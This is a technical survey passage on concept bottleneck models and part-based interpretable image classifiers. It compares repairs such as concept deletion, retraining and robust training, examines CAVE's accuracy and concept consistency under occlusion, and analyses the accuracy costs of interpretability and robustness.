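| Training → test | Linear CBM, before → after deletion | HCBM, before → after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Bed with cat → bed with dog | 90.6% → 76.4% | 91.2% → 91.2% |
| Bed with dog → bed with cat | 91.8% → 77.4% | 90.2% → 88.0% |
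| Table with books → table with cat | 82.4% → 82.4% | 79.2% → 78.6% |
| Table with books → table with dog | 80.0% → 78.2% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| Table with cat → table with dog | 82.2% → 77.2% | 82.2% → 80.2% |
| Table with dog → table with cat | 83.2% → 77.2% | 83.6% → 78.0% |
| Average | 85.0% → 78.1% | 84.8% → 83.1% |

Deletion raised accuracy in only one of the twelve cases, by 0.4 points, so it was a poor repair for either model here. It reduced the HCBM's accuracy less than the linear model's, but mainly on beds. On the four table shifts, the HCBM's average accuracy after deletion was only about one point higher than the linear model's.

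After the deletion, the linear CBM recognized none of the beds, down from 78%, which the first row does not show. The HCBM still recognized 82%, down from 87%. The researchers conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat shortcut, but the test beds had dogs on them, and the model had recognized most of those beds before the deletion. Its "cat" score must therefore have counted as evidence for "bed" even in pictures without cats, either because it also responded to dogs or bedrooms, or because it was never close to zero.

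#### Why a linear head breaks

A linear head can give weight to a concept just to correct the shape of another concept's effect. A simulation in the HCBM study shows this. Concept A has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true evidence for a class is 0 when A is below 0.5 and 10(A − 0.5) above that. Concept B has no effect of its own, but because of leakage its score is 1 − 2A when A is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

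A straight line in A explains 80% of the variation in the evidence. Adding B raises this to 94%, because apart from random noise the evidence equals

10A + 5B − 5.

At A = 0.1, B is 0.8 and the sum is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0, as it should be. If someone now deletes B because it is irrelevant to the class, the head computes −4 for the same picture, since this sum depends on B.

Deleting a weight without retraining can also leave a class's sum too low for the model to predict that class. Suppose "cat" contributes about 3 to the "bed" sum in every household picture and "pillow" contributes 1, while the next highest class has a sum of 2. Deleting "cat" lowers "bed" from 4 to 1, and the model misses every bed. The model still detects pillows well, and a retrained head could give them more weight. This would explain how accuracy on one class can fall to zero.

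#### A curve for each concept

The HCBM replaces each linear weight with a curve. CLIP scores the concepts, and a set of boosted decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, learns to predict each class from the scores. An algorithm called TreeHFD then splits the trees' output into separate effects:

evidence for a class = constant + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f_K(c_K).

The method keeps the concepts whose curves explain the most variation and retrains the trees on them. If a concept's original curve mostly rises or mostly falls, its new curve may go only in that direction. In the simulation, the method explained 99% of the variation and gave B an almost flat curve.

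The full Hoeffding decomposition also includes joint effects of several concepts, but a joint effect must not contain anything that fewer concepts could explain. Under certain conditions, only one decomposition meets this requirement. If B adds no information about the class beyond what A provides, a decomposition without B is valid and is therefore the only one. One condition is that no concept score can be computed exactly from the others. This condition fails when the list has more concepts than the CLIP embedding has dimensions (768), as it did for ImageNet.

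To test this, the researchers added a degraded copy of every concept, made by cutting off its highest scores and adding noise. With five concepts per class, degraded copies made up 35% to 78% of the concepts that linear CBMs selected, depending on the dataset, and 0% to 24% of those the HCBM selected. The HCBM was also far more accurate with very short explanations. With three concepts per class on ImageNet, it reached 55% and the linear CBM 28%. With ten, the HCBM reached 67% and the linear CBM 62%, and on CUB the linear model was slightly ahead.

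Curves don't stop a model from using the background. Before any deletion on Waterbirds, the HCBM recognized 89% of waterbirds on water but only 35% of those on land. The HCBM also can't correct a concept score that CLIP gets wrong. On satellite pictures, it counted "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for a forest, possibly because forests and water have similar colours in them.

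#### Deleting and retraining

Retraining the head on the remaining concepts is safer than deletion alone, as the waterbird experiment shows:

| Model | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CBM, original | 61.2% | 22.1% | 99.7% | 88.3% |
| Linear CBM, retrained on bird concepts | 74.5% | 35.2% | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| HCBM, original | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
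| HCBM, background weights deleted | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| HCBM, retrained on bird concepts | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |

After deletion alone, the HCBM classified nearly every bird as a landbird. Retraining improved both models' accuracy on both unfamiliar combinations of bird and background, but they still misclassified most waterbirds on land, which is too many errors to call them robust. The bird concepts may be incomplete, or their scores may still depend on the background.

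The table omits the linear CBM with its background weights deleted, the "trivial predictor" mentioned earlier, because its published result is puzzling. The model reportedly classified every bird on a familiar background correctly and every bird on an unfamiliar one incorrectly. A perfect background classifier would produce this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a model that no longer uses background concepts. A trivial predictor would instead give every picture the same label.

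### With only the training data

A developer who has no data from the new setting can try to make the explanations more stable during training. Two 2023 methods do this in different ways.

#### Training against changed concepts

Sinha and colleagues followed their attacks on CBMs with a defence called robust concept learning. For each training picture x with true concepts c, an inner loop searches for an almost identical picture x̃ on which the concept predictor g makes larger errors. It repeats the step

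x̃ ← x̃ + ε · sign(∇ loss(g(x̃), c))

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of the original. An outer loop then trains the model to minimize

γ · label loss + λ · concept loss + α · loss(g(x̃), c).

The last term penalizes concept errors on the altered picture. The most robust version usually combined this penalty with hybrid training, which trains only the concept predictor for the first half and then the whole model at a lower learning rate for the second half.

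The table shows how often an attacker could change a targeted concept without changing the label.

| Dataset | Joint training | Robust joint training | Hybrid training | Robust hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 22% | 51% | 18% |
| CUB | 66% | 32% | 59% | 23% |
| Knee X-rays | 62% | 5% | 54% | 1% |

When the attack on CUB both removed and added concepts, the overlap between the old and new concept sets rose from 0.20 to 0.49 with joint training and from 0.25 to 0.54 with hybrid training. About half of the combined set still changed, so the explanations were more stable but far from secure. Hybrid training was weaker than joint training in one test on CUB, where attackers added 23% new concepts with hybrid training and 13% with joint training.

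Sinha and colleagues give the models' error rates only in an extended version of the paper, so the table doesn't show the effect on accuracy. Training on altered pictures often lowers accuracy on clean ones, so a developer should measure label and concept accuracy before and after. Concept accuracy matters especially for the knee X-rays. The attack on the robust hybrid model moved the scores there by an average of only 0.002, but a concept predictor that barely responded to the X-ray would be just as stable.

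Sinha and colleagues tested the defence only against deliberate, nearly invisible changes to images, not against fog or a new camera. The defence trains the concept scores to keep matching the given labels. In CUB, all images of a species share the same concept labels, so a model may learn to predict "yellow belly" from the bird's head. The defence could make that shortcut more stable instead of removing it.

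#### Training for consistent explanations across settings

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, studied explanations that score pixels or other input features rather than named concepts. For one of their datasets, Terra Incognita, which contains animal photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations, they trained networks on some locations and tested them on another. With ordinary training, the explanations' fidelity, a measure of how well they match the network's behaviour, fell from 0.78 at familiar locations to 0.58 at new ones. Even when a network labelled a photograph correctly, the heat map sometimes highlighted tree branches.

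Two training methods designed for shifted data did not solve the problem. Their fidelity at new locations was 0.60 and 0.52. The second method had the smallest drop in fidelity, but only because its explanations were already worse at familiar locations.

Ideally, a network would give the same explanation for the same animal at every location, but no such sets of photographs exist. Li and colleagues instead blend two pictures, x and x′, of the same kind of animal from different locations. Their method, Distributionally Robust Explanations, minimizes

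label loss + λ · D[g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)] + γ(‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁).

Here g(x) is the explanation for x, τ sets the proportions of the blend, and D measures the difference between two explanations. The middle term penalises differences between the explanation of the blended picture and the blend of the two explanations. A heat map that highlighted every pixel equally would avoid this penalty, so the last term favours explanations that highlight only a few pixels.

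Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0% at new locations and from 77.5% to 79.5% on VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections. On a table of urban land data, prediction error fell by 18.5%. Li and colleagues also report that the explanations were more consistent and faithful than those of existing methods. The method needs training data from at least two settings, with a record of which setting each picture came from.

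These experiments don't test this on a CBM. Applying it to one could mean requiring the heat map for "black wings" to be consistent across locations, which might reduce its dependence on the background. But if branches appear behind the animal at every training location, the network can highlight them consistently and still satisfy the penalty. A CBM's heat map for "black wings" could likewise be consistent but fall on the head.

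More recent repairs from training data include pruning the least stable concepts (2026) and MixCEM (2025), but neither trains for stable explanations directly.

### Choosing a repair

A small labelled sample from the new setting can show which part of the model has failed, which helps the developer choose a repair. Suppose a CBM with two classes gets 60% of 200 new pictures right, and people have labelled both the classes and the concepts. The developer first replaces the concept scores with the true concepts, as in a hand correction, and leaves the head unchanged.

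If accuracy rises to 90%, the head works and the concept scores are the problem. Aligning the scores using unlabelled pictures is then a sensible repair if the classifiers supplying the pseudo-labels do better than the CBM on the 200 pictures. Otherwise, relearning the concept vectors from labelled pictures is safer.

If accuracy stays near 60%, the developer can train a new head on the true concepts of 150 pictures and test it on the other 50. If the new head gets about 90% right, the old weights are the problem, and the developer should remove any misleading concepts and retrain the head. If the new head also gets only about 60% right, the concept list is probably incomplete and needs more concepts. With 50 test pictures, only a difference this large is informative, and a model that classifies 200 species would need many more pictures.

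The developer can use the same sample to check whether a repair fixed the label but not the explanation. After alignment, the "water" score should still be low for a duck on a lawn, so the developer should compare each concept's ROC-AUC before and after. The developer should test a refitted head on birds from both the old and the new setting, because a head that has only switched from using "water" to using "land" will fail on the old pictures. After deletion and retraining, the remaining scores may still carry the deleted information. Pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds would show whether the "webbed feet" score now rises when the background is water. After robust training, the developer should run the recombination test, because a "yellow belly" score that doesn't respond to noise may also fail to respond to the belly's color.

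## Classifiers built to be both interpretable and robust

A developer who has not yet chosen a model can avoid some repairs by picking an architecture designed for shifted data. CAVE (Concept Aware Volumes for Explanations) is a useful test case because Pham, Jesslen and colleagues evaluated both its accuracy and its explanations on shifted images in *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (final version 2026). CAVE's concepts are unnamed parts of objects.

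### Matching a picture to points on an object

CAVE is based on an earlier classifier, NOVUM (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). NOVUM represents each class, such as "car", by a cuboid with about 1,100 points on its surface. Each point has a feature vector of 128 numbers.

Every training picture is labelled with the object's pose, the angle from which the camera sees it. The pose determines where each point of the cuboid falls in the picture. Training makes the network's feature at that position similar to the point's vector and unlike the vectors of distant points on the same object, of other classes and of the background. A point at the front of the car cuboid therefore comes to represent whatever cars usually have there.

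The model classifies a new picture without using the cuboid. At each position, it finds the class vector most similar to the picture's feature, then adds up these similarities over all positions. A position can also match a background vector. If an obstacle hides a car's wheels, the visible parts of the car still contribute to the total.

Jesslen and colleagues tested NOVUM on Pascal3D+, a dataset of 12 classes of rigid objects such as buses and chairs. On clean images, NOVUM was 99.5% accurate and a standard ResNet-50 was 99.3% accurate. When obstacles covered 60–80% of the object, NOVUM's accuracy fell to 59.2% and the ResNet-50's to 45.2%. The local vectors matter more than the cuboid. Under the same occlusion, accuracy was 59.0% when a sphere replaced the cuboid, but 44.0% when each class had only a single vector.

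### Reducing a thousand vectors to twenty concepts

NOVUM's class score is an exact sum, but nobody can read an explanation with 1,100 entries per class. Pham and colleagues use k-means clustering to sort each class's vectors into 20 groups of similar ones, and replace each group with a single vector. These 20 vectors are the class's concepts, and the score for class y becomes

s_y = Σᵢ maxⱼ (fᵢ · hⱼ),

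where fᵢ is the picture's feature at position i and hⱼ is a concept of class y. All the vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity.

Here is an invented example with three positions and two concepts per class, named only for convenience:

| Position | Car: wheel | Car: windscreen | Bus: wheel | Bus: side window | Best car match | Best bus match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
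| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | | | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The model outputs "car", with 0.9 from the wheel and 1.4 from the windscreen. Suppose a lamp post now covers position 2, and the best matches there fall to 0.1 for the car and 0.2 for the bus. The sums become 1.6 for the car and 1.3 for the bus, so the label is still right. If the post covers position 3 in the same way, the two classes tie at 1.1.

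CAVE shows the user a concept by tracing the concept's share of the score back to the pixels it came from and highlighting them. It does this with an adapted form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards from layer to layer. As with prototype networks, the user has to work out what the highlighted region represents.

### What the smaller set of vectors costs

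Clustering could lower accuracy because it replaces the original vectors with averages, which fit less well. The table compares NOVUM with CAVE when both use the same shape and annotated poses. ImageNet3D is a larger dataset with 189 usable classes.

| Shape | Pascal3D+, clean | ImageNet3D, clean | Pascal3D+, 60–80% hidden | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuboid | 99.5% → 99.4% | 88.3% → 88.2% | 59.2% → 54.7% | 81.3% → 82.2% |
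| Sphere | 99.2% → 99.0% | 85.8% → 85.3% | 57.9% → 56.5% | 81.6% → 79.8% |
| Ellipsoid | 99.4% → 99.4% | 88.6% → 88.5% | 58.9% → 59.3% | 82.4% → 84.0% |
| Typical 3D model of the class | 99.5% → 99.5% | 87.7% → 87.7% | 58.6% → 59.0% | 83.3% → 83.5% |

On clean pictures, CAVE is at most half a point less accurate than NOVUM. The gap grows to 4.5 points under heavy occlusion when CAVE uses a cuboid, but with an ellipsoid CAVE is slightly more accurate than NOVUM on shifted pictures. Pham and colleagues chose the ellipsoid after comparing the shapes on these same test sets, so its measured advantage may be slightly too large.

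The main version of CAVE is trained without pose annotations. It gets its training poses from Orient-Anything, a pretrained network that estimates which way an object faces. Using these estimates instead of annotated poses lowers accuracy from 99.4% to 99.0% on clean Pascal3D+ pictures, from 88.5% to 84.6% on ImageNet3D, from 81.3% to 76.8% under occlusion and from 84.0% to 80.3% on OOD-CV. Orient-Anything estimates the horizontal viewing angle to within 30 degrees for 94% of the Pascal3D+ training pictures, but for only 48% of those in ImageNet3D.

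### Accuracy against other interpretable models

The next table compares CAVE (trained with estimated poses) to a label-free CBM and four prototype networks. TesNet, PIP-Net and MGProto are later networks related to ProtoPNet. The occlusion column averages scores over three levels of occlusion, where CAVE scored 94.8%, 82.8% and 52.7%.

| Model | Pascal3D+, clean | ImageNet3D, clean | Pascal3D+, occluded | OOD-CV |
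|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 98.4% | 83.3% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 97.4% | 74.0% | 60.5% | 71.2% |
| TesNet | 97.6% | 77.9% | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| PIP-Net | 95.7% | 51.0% | 68.6% | 60.0% |
| MGProto | 97.2% | 64.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
| CAVE | 99.0% | 84.6% | 76.8% | 80.3% |

Accuracy on clean images poorly predicts how the classifiers rank under occlusion. PIP-Net is the least accurate of the six classifiers on clean images but ranks third when obstacles hide part of the object.

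CAVE leads in every column, but the comparison favours it in two ways. It takes 640 × 800 images, while the label-free CBM, ProtoPNet, TesNet and PIP-Net take 224 × 224 images, which have about a tenth as many pixels. Small images lose detail that could help most when little of the object is visible. CAVE also gets pose information during training, unlike the other models. Running CAVE on small images would show how much of its lead comes from the architecture.

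The OOD-CV result is also less settled than the table suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), the label-free CBM led CAVE by 83.6% to 81.4%. The label-free CBM's figure then fell by ten points in the final version, while CAVE's fell by about one. With its earlier figure, the label-free CBM would still beat CAVE with estimated poses and nearly match CAVE with annotated ones. (The earlier version used cuboids and annotated poses. Its occlusion results of 96.9%, 86.6% and 54.7% reappear in the final paper's comparison of shapes.)

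The earlier version also gave accuracy figures for the concept-discovery methods CRAFT, ICE, MCD (which looks for groups of related directions) and PCX (which finds concepts in relevance maps). The final version omits these figures because the methods explain NOVUM without changing its predictions. NOVUM is still 81.7% accurate under occlusion when CRAFT is added. Accuracy could be lower only if NOVUM were run on activations rebuilt from the concepts, which would measure how much the concepts leave out.

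### Measuring whether a concept stays on the same part

Pham and colleagues also evaluated the explanations with three scores, two of which, localization and coverage, they measured only on clean images. Localization measures how well a concept's highlighted area overlaps a part that people have outlined. CAVE scored 0.28 on localization, and the best of the other methods scored 0.25.

CAVE scored 0.80 on coverage, and the label-free CBM came second with 0.56. The coverage formula computes the share of all highlighting that falls on the object, so a model that highlighted only one headlight of a car would score 1. CAVE's score therefore doesn't show that its concepts cover about 80% of the object, as the paper claims.

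The third score, 3D consistency, is available for both clean and shifted pictures. It measures whether a concept highlights the same part of the object in every picture of a class. The researchers project each picture's highlighting onto a 3D model of the class, made of small triangles, and scale the total to 1. For a concept in n pictures, the score is

3D-C = 1 − ½ · (1/n²) Σ ‖Ω(x) − Ω(x′)‖₁,

where Ω(x) lists the amount of highlighting on each triangle for picture x, and the sum covers all pairs of different pictures.

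A simplified example is a bicycle divided into three regions instead of many triangles. In one picture, 0.8 of the highlighting is on the front wheel and 0.2 is on the frame, while in another, 0.5 is on each wheel. The differences for the front wheel, frame and back wheel are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 1.0. Half of that sum is subtracted from 1, so this pair contributes a consistency of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

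| Method | Clean Pascal3D+ | Occluded | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVUM with CRAFT | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM with ICE | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM with MCD | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| NOVUM with PCX | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| TesNet | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| PIP-Net | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MGProto | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
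| CAVE | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

CAVE's concepts have the highest consistency score in every column of the paper's results table, but that score drops by about 40% on shifted images. Under occlusion, CAVE scores barely higher than ProtoPNet, whose score does not fall at all, even though the paper says every method declines.

The averages also understate CAVE's decline. The score leaves out concepts that appear in fewer than half of a class's pictures. Under heavy occlusion, when obstacles hide 60–80% of the object, aeroplanes, boats, buses and trains have no concepts left to score. The reported average falls only from 0.21 at medium occlusion to 0.20 at heavy occlusion, but the average for the eight classes that still have scores falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

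Accuracy and consistency can also move apart. On the OOD-CV pictures with unusual poses, CAVE recognized only 22% of buses, yet the consistency of its bus concepts was 0.25, slightly higher than under any other OOD-CV shift. (There are only about 210 such pictures across all ten classes.)

#### What the score leaves open

A sound concept can still get a low score. Photographs of a car's left and right sides show different triangles, so a concept that correctly highlights the doors in both gets a consistency near 0 for that pair. The score also suits CAVE, whose training ties each vector to a place on the object. A label-free CBM may use a concept such as "made of metal", which has no fixed place on the object.

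CAVE's consistency also depends on the highlighting method. When Pham and colleagues kept the same classifier but replaced their own method with Grad-CAM, a common technique for drawing heat maps, consistency fell from 0.40 to 0.27 on clean pictures and from 0.23 to 0.13 under occlusion.

Most importantly for distribution shift, 3D consistency compares shifted pictures with each other, not with their clean versions, so a concept's score could stay high even if the concept moved from the front wheel to the back wheel in every foggy picture.

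*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) makes a paired comparison of clean and altered CIFAR-10 pictures, using a classifier that retrieves stored prototypes. The test checks whether the best prototype for the altered picture is among the five best for the clean one. With a 16 × 16 patch hidden, a quarter of the picture, it was among them less than 20% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the memory absorbs corrupted variants into a small set of meaningful prototypes is hard to reconcile with this result.

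PIP-Net's robustness ranking depends on the test. It has the lowest 3D consistency on OOD-CV, but *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found its prototypes the most stable under low-level image changes. A prototype can stay stable when noise is added to an image and still highlight different parts of different buses.

### Whether the highlighted part supplies the evidence

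CAVE's score is an exact sum over positions, but the feature at a wheel's position can also contain information from the surroundings, because deep networks mix information across the image before comparing it with concepts or prototypes.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this mixing in part- and prototype-based vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They ran each highlighted region on its own through the network. On CUB, accuracy fell by 40 points for ProtoPNet and 82 points for the more recent ProtoViT. It fell by 33 points for the model from *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), which had reported more stable prototypes than earlier work in most settings.

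Isolated regions are also an unfamiliar input, which could account for some of the loss. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions, but this recovered only part of the accuracy. In another test, they painted over a part with the picture's average colour and measured how much evidence the model still assigned to it. For example, a model retains 90% of the evidence if a wing contributes 2.0 before and 1.8 afterwards. The existing models retained 75–95%.

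The study's own classifier, IsoPartFormer, retained 3%. It processes each part separately and adds up the evidence, with extra terms for pairs of parts. Each term depends only on the pixels of the part or pair that the explanation names. IsoPartFormer was more accurate than the existing part-based models on average across 11 benchmarks, but all 11 use ordinary test pictures. The study did not test CAVE, whose features also come from a network that combines neighbouring pixels.

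In an occlusion test, *Beyond Patches* (2025) hid up to 30% of each picture around the model's most active concept. Its part-based network lost accuracy more slowly than ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. The paper attributes this to the network's wider, overlapping concepts. Another possible explanation is that some of the evidence attributed to the hidden part came from elsewhere in the picture.

#### Removing the background before classifying

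*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) similarly restricts the classifier to the whole object and tests it on new backgrounds. One network takes in the full picture and selects the patches that belong to the object. A second network then classifies the picture from those patches alone.

The stage at which the model removes the background affects its accuracy. In a control experiment on Waterbirds that used the true outline of each bird, removing the background from the input gave 97.2% accuracy on the worst group. Removing it from the network's late features gave only 84.0%, because those features already contained information about the background.

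The two-stage model reached 97.0% when it used outlines it had found itself. Most of this robustness came from the pretrained backbone, DINOv2, which reached 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The two-stage design helped more on ImageNet-9, where the test images show objects on random backgrounds. The two-stage model was 91.1% accurate there, compared with 87.1% for a DINOv2 model of the same size, and its accuracy on standard ImageNet was only 0.3 points lower.

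The explanation is less detailed than CAVE's. It guarantees that the second network used nothing outside the selected region, but it does not show which part of that region decided the label. The first network still sees the background, so the background can influence which region is selected. However, a user can inspect the discovered parts and drop one that follows a misleading object, without retraining.

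### Where these designs are likely to help

CAVE suits objects with a stable shape and recognizable parts, especially when occlusion is the main concern. Its tests on shifted data cover only 10 to 12 classes of vehicles, furniture and similar objects, because the 189-class dataset contains only clean images. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed shape per class does not work well for bodies that bend, such as people. A goldfinch opening its wings would probably cause the same difficulty, and telling apart 200 bird species with nearly the same shape would be a harder test than telling a bus from a chair.

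Some concepts are ambiguous even for rigid objects. One boat concept highlights only the stern in some pictures and both ends in others, because the two ends look alike. A bicycle's "front wheel" concept sometimes highlights the back wheel when the camera angle is extreme. A user who needs named attributes, or wants to correct them by hand, still needs a concept bottleneck model (CBM).

There is little evidence on how prototype models handle unfamiliar medical images. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found that only four of 101 core studies tried to detect or reject unknown inputs. If a scan from a new machine resembles none of the stored prototypes, a model that cannot abstain may match it to an unrelated one and show the doctor that match as its explanation.

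## Working out what interpretability and robustness cost in accuracy

Adding a concept layer to a classifier, making a concept model more robust, and using it on shifted pictures can each lower accuracy. Papers often report only a combined figure, although each effect needs its own comparison:

- The **cost of the concept layer** is the accuracy a model loses because its label has to come from concept scores. The comparison model has the same backbone and training pictures but no concept layer.
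- The **cost of a repair** is the accuracy on clean pictures that a concept model loses when a developer makes it more robust. The comparison model is the same concept model before the repair.
- The **loss under shift** is the difference between one model's accuracy on clean and on shifted pictures. Blaming the concepts for it requires the same figure for a model without concepts.

### What the concept layer costs

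In their corruption study, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues compared their three CBMs with a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP, two classifiers that use the same CLIP encoder but no concepts. Zero-shot CLIP picks the class name that best matches the picture. Corrupted accuracy is the average over ten corruptions at severity 3.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Loss | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted | Loss |
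|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4% | 59.1% | 22.3 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% | 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% | 50.8% | 26.9 |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% | 35.1% | 40.7 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 17.6 | 55.4% | 41.0% | 14.4 |

On ImageNet, the label-free CBM is 4.2 points less accurate than the probe on clean pictures (75.5% against 79.7%) and 3.5 points less accurate on corrupted ones (53.2% against 56.7%). Under corruption, the CBM keeps 70% of its clean accuracy and the probe keeps 71%, so the smaller gap on corrupted pictures doesn't show that concepts made the model more robust.

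On CUB, DCBM is 5.6 points less accurate than the probe on clean pictures and 24.0 points less accurate on corrupted ones, so testing only on clean pictures would greatly underestimate the gap on corrupted ones. DCBM's accuracy falls from 75.8% to 35.1%, but the concepts don't explain all 40.7 points of that drop, because the probe loses 22.3 points without using any concepts.

Zero-shot CLIP loses the least accuracy on both datasets, mainly because it starts from a lower accuracy, so it is more useful as a minimum standard. On corrupted images, three models do worse than zero-shot CLIP, even though it has seen no training images from the task: DCBM on both datasets, the post-hoc CBM on ImageNet, and the label-free CBM on CUB.

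Part of the measured accuracy loss comes from keeping explanations short. The CBMs' heads have a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and making it ten times heavier cut DCBM's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 48.6%. When the researchers kept DCBM's concepts but refitted its head with a penalty that doesn't force weights to zero, clean accuracy rose by 3.7 points, more than a third of DCBM's 9.9-point loss. Using 128 concepts instead of 2,048 also lowered DCBM's accuracy, to 60.2%.

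Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little, because the researchers trained each CBM three times and kept the version that did best on the clean test images.

### What missing concepts cost

The study that introduced MixCEM shows how much the cost in accuracy depends on whether the concept list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each model on complete and incomplete lists for CUB and for the animal dataset AwA2. The models below start from the same pretrained backbone, and the standard network has the hybrid CBM's architecture but no concept training. All figures are for clean pictures.

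| Dataset | Concepts | Standard network | Plain CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 71.18% | 70.97% | 73.65% | 76.67% |
| CUB-Incomplete | 22 | 71.42% | 56.46% | 72.13% | 74.42% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 89.20% | 87.52% | 88.18% | 91.07% |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 9 | 89.33% | 76.28% | 89.39% | 90.12% |

With the complete list of CUB concepts, the plain CBM is 0.2 points less accurate than the standard network, which is less than the variation between training runs. With a quarter of the concept groups, the gap is 15.0 points. On AwA2, the gap grows from 1.7 to 13.1 points.

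The complete lists are unusually favourable, because the species-wide labels in both datasets almost determine the species. A hospital's list of findings is unlikely to determine a diagnosis so completely, so a developer shouldn't expect the loss in accuracy to be near zero.

The hybrid CBM and the CEM have an extra path that lets them avoid the accuracy loss from missing concepts, but the same path exposes them to leakage poisoning. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the choice of concepts fundamentally limits the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that CEMs may be less interpretable than plain CBMs.

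The CEM's 5.5-point lead over the standard network on CUB also doesn't cleanly measure what concepts contribute, because the standard network never saw the concept labels. The problem is worse on CelebA, where the classes are combinations of eight facial attributes and the concept models learn six of those attributes as concepts. The hybrid CBM is 35% accurate there and the standard network 25%, but the hybrid was trained on labels for most of the attributes that define the classes. A fairer baseline would also learn to predict the concepts, but wouldn't have to base its class prediction on them.

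### When a more robust model is worth its cost

A repair that lowers clean accuracy can still pay if enough of the pictures in use are corrupted. Suppose it loses c points on clean pictures and gains g points on corrupted ones, and a share p of all pictures is corrupted. Overall accuracy then changes by p·g − (1 − p)·c, which is positive when

p > c / (c + g).

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues don't calculate this break-even point, but it follows from their results for removing the least stable concepts. These are the values for CUB:

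| Model | Clean points lost | Corrupted points gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.4 | 3.2 | 11% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% |

If 10% of the pictures are corrupted, pruning raises DCBM's overall accuracy by 0.5 points and lowers the post-hoc CBM's by 1.3 points. On ImageNet, the gains are smaller, and the shares of corrupted pictures at which pruning breaks even are between 13% and 42%.

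The calculation assumes that the corrupted pictures in deployment resemble the study's, with all ten corruptions equally common and at medium severity. It also assumes that one model handles every picture. An operator who can recognize corrupted pictures could send only those to the pruned model and avoid the trade-off.

Finally, it treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on a corrupted picture does three times as much harm, g counts three times and the post-hoc CBM's break-even share falls to 23%.

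Small measurement errors can change the break-even share considerably when c and g are close. If both of the post-hoc CBM's figures were off by half a point, its break-even share could be from 32% to 62%, whereas DCBM's would be at most 10%.

The same formula can compare two different models. Zero-shot CLIP is 1.5 points less accurate than the unpruned DCBM on clean ImageNet pictures but 5.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones, so it is more accurate overall once more than 21% of the pictures are corrupted. The linear probe is more accurate than the CBMs on both kinds of picture, and therefore at any mix of the two. In this study, the reason for accepting a CBM has to be its explanations or the chance to correct them.

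### When concepts can raise accuracy

With unlimited training data from the setting where the model will be used, a CBM with a linear concept layer and a linear head can't be more accurate than the best linear probe. The two layers multiply the embedding by two matrices in a row, which is the same as multiplying it by one. A linear probe can therefore copy any such CBM, though the reverse may not be true.

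Real training data are limited, though, and the probe's extra freedom lets it fit accidents of the sample or a misleading background. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, work out when the restriction to concepts helps. They describe each concept as a direction in a d-dimensional embedding and compare a model limited to K concepts with one that uses the whole embedding. For n training pictures, their first theorem gives the concept model's expected squared error as

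R_concept = [1 − n(d − K) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_probe + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε.

R_probe is the error of the model without concepts. The misspecification ε measures how much of the true labelling rule lies outside the concept directions. If the concepts capture the whole rule, ε is 0 and the concept model has the lower error, especially when the list of concepts is short. The factor in front of ε grows with the training set size n, so missing concepts do more harm when the training set is larger.

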